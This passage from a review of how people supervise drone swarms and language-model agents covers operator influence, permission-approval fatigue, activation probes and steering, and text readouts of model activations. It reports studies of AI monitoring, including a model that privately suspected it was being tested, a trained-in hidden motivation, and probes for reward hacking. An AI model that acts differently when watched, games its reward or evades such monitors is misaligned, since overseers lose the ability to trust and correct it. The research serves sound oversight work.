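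An intervention here means ordering a collective to abandon a target that at least 10% of its members already support. Operators intervened about twice as often with the original model as with the bias-reducing one, which fits the original model's tendency to rush to nearby targets. The baseline's figure is harder to interpret because its drones could not recruit one another, so much of the support operators cancelled probably came from the operators' own earlier commands.

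With the original model, difficult decisions were more likely to be correct when operators gave commands more often (r = 0.58). The bias-reducing model showed no such pattern, and the correlation was slightly negative with the baseline (r = −0.19), perhaps because operators in trouble gave more commands. A designer who wants results to depend less on a busy or inexperienced operator has good reason to prefer the bias-reducing model.

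The baseline led the bias-reducing model by 4.5 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Operators used the baseline after practising with the other two models, and always made the easy decisions before the difficult ones in that trial. The comparison between the other two models is fairer because Cody and colleagues balanced their order. In that comparison, the bias-reducing model led by 10 percentage points overall (p = 0.04) and by 25 on difficult decisions (p < 0.001). The analysis seems to treat each operator's decisions as independent, so the overall lead is less certain than its p-value suggests.

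All 28 operators ranked the baseline the easiest of the three to understand, but also the least responsive. They felt less time pressure with it, presumably because its collectives never moved without an order. But if an operator had been distracted for five minutes, the baseline collectives would have waited, while the bias-reducing ones would have kept making choices, about three-quarters of them correct.

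### Too much influence

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) studied whether an operator can have too much control. Simulated robots chose a site using rules based on honeybees, and the operator influenced them by placing short-lived beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby, while a strong one also drew robots out of the hub.

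In the first simulation, an operator knew of an excellent site but not of the traps around it, and kept trying to attract robots there with beacons. Weak beacons protected the swarm from the operator's ignorance, limiting losses to at most 21% of the robots, compared with at least 80% when the beacons were strong.

Thirty-six people then used strong beacons to guide 100 robots in three runs each, lasting up to about 16 minutes. In one run the map was accurate, in another it left out the best site, and in the third it gave most or all of the sites the wrong values. A third of the participants could have eight beacons in place at once and a third could have only one. The rest had one beacon plus a limiter, software that restricted how many robots could leave in a given direction until the earlier ones returned. The table shows how many of 12 runs ended with the best site:

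| | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon and limiter | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site 34% of the time, or about 4 runs in 12.

With an accurate map and eight beacons, four of the twelve runs ended without the swarm making a choice. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators who knew the right answer could still keep the swarm from reaching the level of agreement it needed if they kept placing beacons. When the map was wrong, more beacons seemed to help, because operators used them to explore and check the map.

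Each cell of the table holds only twelve runs, and even the gap between 6 and 11 with an accurate map was not significant. The number of beacons had no significant effect by itself, but its effect depended on the quality of the information (p = 0.02). This interaction supports adjusting the operator's influence to what the operator knows, but it does not establish the best setting for any one case.

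Testing only on simulated operators can mislead designers, as the limiter's results show. With two simulated operators, the limiter produced the best results, raising success to 52% and 63%, while the other settings reached between 33% and 46%. With real people it came last, at 50%, compared with 61% for one beacon and 69% for eight. One of the simulated operators kept pushing for whichever site the map favoured, so restraining it helped. Real operators often noticed that the map was wrong, but the limiter left them too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that the right amount of influence depends on the operator's skill as well as the information, although they did not measure skill separately.

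They also noticed that people spent much of their time trying to get the swarm to settle, and suggested letting the operator make the final choice. The "decide" command in the four-collective task allows roughly this once a target has enough support.

### An automated supervisor for agents

A supervisor who intervenes too often can also harm a team of language-model agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model, rather than a human, as the supervisor. Five agents with different roles searched for the answers to questions. Whenever one agent passed its work to another, the supervisor could let the message through, add guidance, or reject it and make the agent try again. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the wording of the agents' answers matches the correct answers.

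| Supervisor | Score | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, on about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, on about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team slower and less accurate, and both effects grew when it intervened more often. The trained supervisor improved the scores at both settings and added far fewer turns.

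The training taught the supervisor when to intervene separately from how. Shen and colleagues took a state s that the agents had reached, tried G different interventions there, and let the agents continue several times after each one. They also let the agents continue several times without any intervention. If R̄ⱼ is the average score after intervention j and b the average without one, the priority of the state is

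q(s) = (1/G) Σⱼ |R̄ⱼ − b|.

This resembles the earlier measure of a lever's strength, averaged over several possible commands. The supervisor learned to rank states by q, and learned separately which interventions led to better scores than b. Because q uses absolute differences, a state where every intervention would lower the score ranks as high as one where every intervention would raise it. A high q therefore means only that intervening would change the score, and the supervisor still has to find an intervention that improves it.

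Supervising a single agent was easier. With about one intervention per task, the untrained supervisor raised the average score by 1.8 points and the trained one by 6.7. Without training, the same model helped less, or did harm, when it was used to write a plan beforehand or check the answer afterwards. The models were small and the tasks were all searches, so the figures do not transfer directly to stronger agents, let alone to people. But they make it plausible that an operator who comments on every handoff could lower the quality of the work as well as delay it.

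### Seeing when to step in

Human operators first have to notice that something needs their attention. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for people who run several agents for hours at a time. The interface draws the agents at desks in a pixel-art office and shows each one's actions, files, terminal and use of time. The user can send a message that interrupts an agent's current turn, though this may leave an action half done. The user can also edit the task description, but the agent reviews it only after the turn ends, so a mistaken action in that turn runs to completion.

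Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded sessions. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had to steer a running agent, so the study doesn't show whether AgentGUI helps people intervene at better moments.

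AgentGUI can also have another language model audit an agent's work once the agent stops, which avoids interrupting it mid-task. The auditor breaks the task into criteria, checks the files against them, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In 50 runs per model, one audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 92% to 98% for one with 9 billion. But the test checked only whether the required files existed. It also had no comparison group of agents told to continue without an audit, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

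### How earlier work affects attention

How well an operator can intervene also depends on what they have just been doing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of moving drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

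When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than when it had been the smaller size all along. They tended to report a lower workload when it grew slightly. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. After changes of eight drones or more, the effect on workload faded, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew and rose when it shrank.

Hunt and colleagues suggest enlarging swarms in small steps and using larger changes to "shock" operators out of the strain left by a busy period. Small steps are sensible, but large increases seem risky because they lowered accuracy and some participants described stress or panic. The paper reports no significance tests for these patterns, and participants only watched. Still, a designer should not assume that an operator recovers as soon as the number of drones falls.

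### Approving and interrupting agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, so users must decide dozens of times a day whether to intervene. Field data show that users gradually stop making each of these decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

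Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Well-chosen questions from the agent could save operators some of the work of deciding when to intervene.

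The user's skill also matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from an expert in the subject set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. A language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert partly because their sessions went well.

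Requiring many approvals provides much less protection than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran a controlled test of whether people catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

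An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The human testers caught six that it let through, and 110 would have passed both. Anthropic has since made this check the default for many users. It returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Neither point is likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

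Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Reviewing the code does not make up for a careless approval, because finished code can look sound even if the agent exposed a password while writing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, because the approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

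People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to perform a single action but 39% of proposed plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also arrive less often and early enough for a correction to change everything that follows. This favours asking the operator about the plan and about irreversible actions, and leaving routine steps to an automated check. A rejection should also include a reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if the user wanted the agent to leave the matter alone.

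## Reading and adjusting a model's internal state

The controls for language-model agents described so far all work through words or permissions. An operator edits a plan, sends a message or refuses an action, then reads more text to find out what happened. Researchers can also read part of a model's internal computation and change it directly. In principle, this lets an operator monitor an agent without relying on its own report and influence it without having to word a request well.

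A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot model from Meta, each list contains 5,120 numbers. People can't interpret such a list directly, so an interface has to translate it.

### Training a probe

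A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates one fact from an activation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read what LLaMa2Chat-13B had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no large set of real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known types. They ended each one with the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" and recorded the activation of the last token. The probe then calculates

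p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability, p. Training adjusts θ until p is high for, say, users with a college education and low for everyone else. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

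An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. A model could represent a user's age without using it to recommend a restaurant. To find out whether age affects the recommendation, someone has to change the activations that represent it and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a chosen direction v to the activation, with strength N, while the model is writing:

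x′ = x + Nv

Chen and colleagues did this at ten of the model's layers for every new token. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions and counted a success if GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user.

The obvious choice for v is the probe's own weights, θ. But a different set of probes, trained on the end of the user's last message without the added sentence, steered better and read slightly worse:

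| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Correct readings, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful steering, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful steering, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

A display and a dial with the same label can therefore use different directions, so good evidence that one works is not good evidence that the other does.

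Steering towards one attribute can also shift another. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x = (1, 2), and that the weights were (1, −0.5) for a college education and (0.8, −1) for a high income. The probes would give

education: 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, or 50%
income: 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.2, or 23%

Adding (2, 0) changes the activation to (3, 2), and the probes now give

education: 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, or 88%
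income: 0.8 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, or 60%

The operator wanted the model to represent the user as better educated, but the change also made it represent the user as richer. Adding (2, 1.6) instead would raise education to 77% and leave income at 23%. Designers can correct only the side effects they have a probe for, and later layers may mix the two attributes again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the four attributes independently.

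### A dashboard for the chatbot's picture of its user

Their prototype, TalkTuner, used these probes to show the model's top estimate for each attribute beside an ordinary chat window. It gave a confidence percentage for each estimate and updated both during the conversation. Users could pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to 100% male, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, asked a chatbot for advice about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with the chatbot alone, one with the display, and one with the display and controls. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. Over all turns, they matched more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

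These figures measure how accurately the chatbot guessed who its users were, not how accurately the dashboard showed the chatbot's state. One man found that the dashboard listed him as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The dashboard had apparently reflected the chatbot's wrong guess accurately, which explained the bad answer and showed him which setting to change.

The controls had effects that their labels did not suggest. When a participant who had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. In their own earlier tests, this control had also changed a factual claim. The chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but said there were none after they steered it to treat the user as poorer. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male.

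Participants strongly wanted to see what the model had inferred about them (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00), although five found the inferences uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had identified them. That accuracy is a poor guide to whether its advice can be trusted, since a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still give bad advice. Nobody asked participants to predict how an answer would change before they pressed a button. They learned the effects by experimenting, which does little harm with a draft itinerary but could be expensive once an agent has started booking.

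### Whether a slider does what its label promises

Later work has replaced the fixed attributes with sliders for preferences and style. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) found directions for preferences such as budget or luxury in five small open models. Each model's writing deteriorated when steering went beyond a certain strength, so the interface mapped a scale from −100 to 100 onto the usable range. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) gives another reason to limit the range. It tested 50 behaviours and found that a trait's expression first rose with steering strength and then fell, so an operator who sees too little effect and turns the slider up may get even less. The response also differed between types of behaviour, so practice with one slider may not prepare an operator for another.

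In *Steerable Chatbots*, fourteen people tried three ways of setting the strength: moving a slider, choosing repeatedly between pairs of answers before the conversation, or letting the system infer a setting from their messages. The strength was moderately correlated with the preference expressed in the chatbot's answers when people used the slider (r = 0.54), but the correlation was near zero when they chose between pairs (r = 0.04). One participant's choices led the system to set a strong preference for cheap gifts, so the participant had to keep asking for designer brands. These requests worked against the setting, which probably weakened the correlation. People did not feel significantly more in control with any of the three methods than with an ordinary chatbot.

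Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, let the model's own variation determine which sliders to offer. Their system writes 30 drafts for the same prompt, averages the activations of each draft, and finds the directions along which the drafts differ most. A second model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name. Moving the sliders changes each new activation h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …),

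where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, each v is a direction of length 1, and each α is a slider's position between −1.5 and 1.5. With one slider at its limit, the addition is one and a half times as long as the original activation.

Sixteen people revised short texts with these sliders and with typed instructions. With the sliders, they took 3.2 minutes per task and gave mental demand a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 minutes and a rating of 5 with instructions. Although the sliders took less effort, participants were divided on which method gave them more control, with nine choosing the sliders and seven the instructions. Several wanted both methods together.

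Participants also gave median ratings of 5 out of 7 for whether the labels described the changes accurately and whether the text changed as expected. The median was 4.5 for whether a slider changed only what its label described, which was not reliably above the midpoint. Thirteen participants turned on a view that highlighted the changed words, so most of them did not rely on the label alone.

This is fairly encouraging, but participants gave their ratings after seeing what the sliders did, when even a vague label can easily seem accurate. One of the sliders for a team announcement was called "Tone", which would fit almost any change in style and doesn't indicate which way to move it. The controls are also specific to a prompt, so a slider called "Formality" may behave differently in the next task.

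Other methods offer many more directions to label. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a weighted combination of them. Researchers then name each direction by inspecting the text in which it is active. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they judge a name by how well it predicts when the direction will be active, but a name that predicts well may fail when the data change. Predicting when a direction will be active also does not test what happens when someone turns it up.

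In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use single neurons instead of a learned dictionary. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the activation when it fires. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Reading and steering had to be tested separately, as with the dashboard's two sets of probes.

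### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question its designers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn an activation into ordinary English. They start with two copies of the model. One receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If R(z) is the recovered activation, training reduces the average of

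‖h − R(z)‖².

This formula scores a text only by how well it helps the second copy rebuild the numbers, so a text can score well without accurately describing what the model represents.

The descriptions can still reveal things that the model's own text leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. In another experiment, automated auditors tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

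Some descriptions are false. One mentioned a white jacket that was not in the text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of such errors does not fall with training. An operator can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods, but an operator who sees a single description beside an approval button can do neither.

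In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also tested whether descriptions could identify the cause of a mistake. They gave a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to work out from the description alone whether the mark had caused the mistake. The judge's results improved early in training, but improved little with further training or with changes to the method.

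Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Operators who want to change a model's behaviour need that prediction, so text readouts may help them estimate the model's state without helping them decide what to change.

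Some related tools may suit an interface better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer written questions about activations, so an operator could ask about a specific suspicion instead of reading a general description. The Jacobian lens, recently improved by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, lists the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. It needs only one linear calculation per layer, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on a task to earn its reward. An interface could run such probes on every action and produce a written description only when one detects a problem.

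Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He argues that this loss of information makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. His team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

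None of this work tested whether text readouts help people supervising a running agent intervene better. The auditors in Anthropic's experiment were language-model agents. The case for giving these readouts to ordinary operators therefore rests on what specialists have done with them, usually after the event and with time to check.

### Several models at once

All three studies of people using internal controls involved one person and one model. They don't show what happens when an operator adjusts one agent in a team, where there are further reasons to expect surprises.

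Suppose the team comparing suppliers has an agent that checks delivery times, and the operator turns up that agent's dial labelled "caution". The agent marks more suppliers as risky, and the orchestrator drops every marked supplier. The label describes the agent's behaviour accurately, but the team chooses from a shorter list without having examined any supplier more carefully. Turning up the same dial on the orchestrator might have led it to order more checks. To predict the result, the operator has to know both what the direction does inside one model and how the other agents will respond to the changed messages.

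Displays also become harder to use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of 59 actions per coding session. If thirty agents each took that many actions and a probe wrongly flagged 1% of them, operators would see about 18 false alarms. The team could also fail without triggering an alarm. If one agent misreads a price and three others rely on its summary, a probe for deception should flag none of the four, because none is deceiving anyone.

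Many operators could not use these tools. Steering requires direct access to a model's activations, which customers who use a commercial model through its maker's service usually don't have. *Steerable Chatbots* had to leave out closed models for this reason. A probe or a direction is also specific to the model it came from, so a team built from three different models needs three sets.

Designers with access to the model's internal state can measure how a dial affects the team's decision in the same way they would test an edited message, by comparing repeated runs from the same saved state. The dial's label could then read "Caution: at this setting, the team dropped one more supplier in 6 of 10 runs". This is clumsier than a single word, but it describes the outcome the operator is trying to influence.

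## Testing whether operators can predict and steer

A designer can learn what a control does by running the system repeatedly, but finding out whether operators would know what it does or choose it at the right moment requires testing with people. Each requirement for the interface needs a different test. The tester checks estimation by asking operators what the system is doing and what it will do next, and checks whether they can identify levers by asking what would happen if an input changed. To check whether they can carry out a choice, the tester gives them an outcome to bring about.

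### Asking about the present and the near future

Situation-awareness probes are short factual questions that operators answer during a task. Cody and colleagues wrote theirs as templates, such as "Which Collective is investigating Target _?", and filled in a suitable number when they asked, so operators in different situations got comparable questions. They asked twelve questions in all, the first 50 seconds into the trial and the rest about once a minute.

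The scores should be read against the success rate from guessing, which differs between questions. An operator who guesses will be right half the time on "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" but only a quarter of the time on "Which collective will make the next decision?", which has four possible answers. A score of 76% is therefore 52% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the first question and 68% of the way on the second.

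The levels of awareness also overlap. Roundtree and colleagues class "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?" as a comprehension question, although an operator can read the answer in the target's window. They count five perception questions and four comprehension questions, whereas Cody and colleagues count four perception questions and five comprehension questions. A gap of a few points between scores at the two levels therefore means little.

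The task kept running while these operators answered, so they could look at the display after hearing the question. This tests whether the interface makes information easy to find, but not whether operators already had it in mind. The usual alternative is to freeze the task. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, a tablet study with 20 simulated robots. They paused each five-minute task twice and hid the screen while operators answered 14 questions. Operators could choose "I don't know", which discouraged guessing.

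People who answered more of these questions correctly tended to get the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance). Their ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues analysed only the second attempt at each task, partly because it produced more significant correlations, so −0.61 probably overstates the link. But the study does not support replacing the questions with self-ratings.

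A tester can also stop a recording of a collective or an agent team and ask what happens next. One recording makes a poor answer key if chance plays a part, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out for language models. It is better to replay the system many times from the saved state and ask operators for a probability. The tester can then score each answer as

(p − y)²,

where p is the operator's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a collective chooses target B in 70% of replays. An operator who gives B a 70% chance will average 0.21, one who says 50% will average 0.25, and one who is certain of B will average 0.30. The last operator named the likeliest winner and still scored worst, because the score penalises unjustified certainty.

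### Asking what a change would do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's output. In its basic form, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In its counterfactual form, the person also sees the output, then predicts what it would be for an altered input. The counterfactual form is closer to what an operator does when looking for a way to influence the system, because the operator has to predict how each available command would change the output.

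To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers can ask for each prediction twice. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then sees the same material with an explanation. Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. The gain is A₁ − A₀. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain possible:

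normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose an operator predicts how 20 changes, such as a shorter delivery limit, would affect a team of agents comparing suppliers. The operator gets 12 right without an explanation and 15 with one, a gain of 15 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, which means the number of errors fell by three-eighths. A normalised gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative one means it misled the operator.

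Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 language models that explained their own answers. They used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age. The normalised gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, which is good evidence that the explanations contained useful information. But for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these pairs, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

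Those predictors were language models, and people seem to gain much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, a normalised gain of about 0.05. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

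In the same study, the average gain was about 15 percentage points when a stronger language model made the predictions and about 31 when a weaker one did. These gains are not exactly comparable with people's, because the models could decline to predict while people had to guess. Still, a model and a person made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so designers should not use a model in place of operators to test an explanation.

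Accuracy depended far more on how the question was changed than on whether people saw an explanation. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some". When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Explanations raised this only to 40%. This is a bad sign for steering, because operators often intervene to change an assumption.

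Yes-or-no answers are also simpler than most of what agents produce. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer texts. Explanations made news summaries easier to predict, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

Testing whether operators can predict a lever's effect requires a reliable measurement of that effect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get one. Its system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompt, and samples 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30.

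The predictor then judges whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. The ineffective edits are plausible wrong answers because the model that investigated each case had selected them as promising candidates to test. Leaving out effects between 15 and 50 points keeps the correct answers clear, but it makes the test easier than real work, where many edits have moderate effects.

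Three tools for reading activations gave no advantage over the transcript on this test. Karvonen and colleagues found a likely reason in the descriptions from natural language autoencoders, which usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But for the edits that worked, the descriptions explicitly presented one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

### Giving operators an outcome to bring about

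An operator can predict every effect correctly and still send the command too late or to the wrong place. Cody and colleagues used measures such as accuracy, decision time and number of commands, which are sensible for a mission. They are weaker as a test of steering because the original and bias-reducing models were designed to find the same target that the operators wanted, so the system might have reached a correct decision without the operator's influence.

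A steering test should therefore assign an outcome that the system would seldom reach by itself, such as moving Collective II to its second-best target within five minutes. Suppose this happens in 2 of 10 replays without commands and in 8 of 10 trials with an operator. The operator has added 60 percentage points, or 0.75 of the possible improvement by the formula for normalised gain. The tester should also record what it cost:

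| Measure | Drone collectives | Agents comparing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Collective II moves to the assigned target | The final report applies the new delivery limit |
| Side effects | Another collective loses its best target | The agents drop a supplier that meets the limit |
| Time | From the assignment to the end of the move | From the new limit to the corrected report |
| Commands | Requests accepted and refused | Messages, edits and restarts |

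Combining these measures into one score would hide important differences, since a fast operator who disrupts two other collectives may be worse than a slow one who disrupts none. To measure side effects, evaluators also need to compare the results with runs where nobody intervened.

Before each trial, the tester can ask how many commands the operator expects to need and what else will change. This helps to distinguish understanding from persistence, because an operator who correctly predicts that two commands will be enough probably understands the control better than one who repeats the command until it works. In a few trials, the tester should set an outcome that no available command can produce, for example because the collective has already committed to another target. An operator who understands the system should recognise this and stop trying.

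### Controls that do nothing

Questionnaires are much cheaper than these tests, but people can be pleased with a control that has no effect. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings that were supposed to adjust a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when the settings were present, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, viewers often held themselves responsible, even if the settings worked at random.

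The effect on satisfaction is probably smaller than it first appeared. In the 2018 study, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) partly repeated the experiment with 762 people, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had one that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points. The effect may have been larger in the earlier study because it displayed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider gave people something new to read.

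Ratings of control still did not differ much between the real slider and the fake one. Using either was associated with feeling slightly more in control, by about the same estimated amount. Testers can check for this effect by disconnecting a control in some trials and telling the operator only afterwards. If operators rate a disconnected "caution" dial as highly as a working one, their ratings are not evidence that the dial does anything. For safety, these trials should be run in a simulator.

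Higher confidence or trust also doesn't show that operators can predict a system better. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident, but their predictions barely improved. When an interface had a clearer summary, reviewers of agents' work were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Trust is useful only when it matches how reliable the system is, so a design that raises trust in a faulty system makes matters worse.

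### What team performance can and cannot show

The joint performance of operator and system is a better measure than satisfaction, but it can rise only because the automation improves. For example, the bias-reducing collectives with the dot display reached 75% accuracy, but that figure does not show how little the operators added.

The largest body of evidence on joint performance comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. It mainly compares a person and an AI system working together with whichever of the two performed better alone. On average, the combination did worse (g = −0.23), though it did better than people working alone (g = 0.64).

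These results are compatible. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 76%. The AI has helped the person but would have done better alone. The comparison therefore does not show that AI makes people worse at their work, or that every combination is worse than the AI alone.

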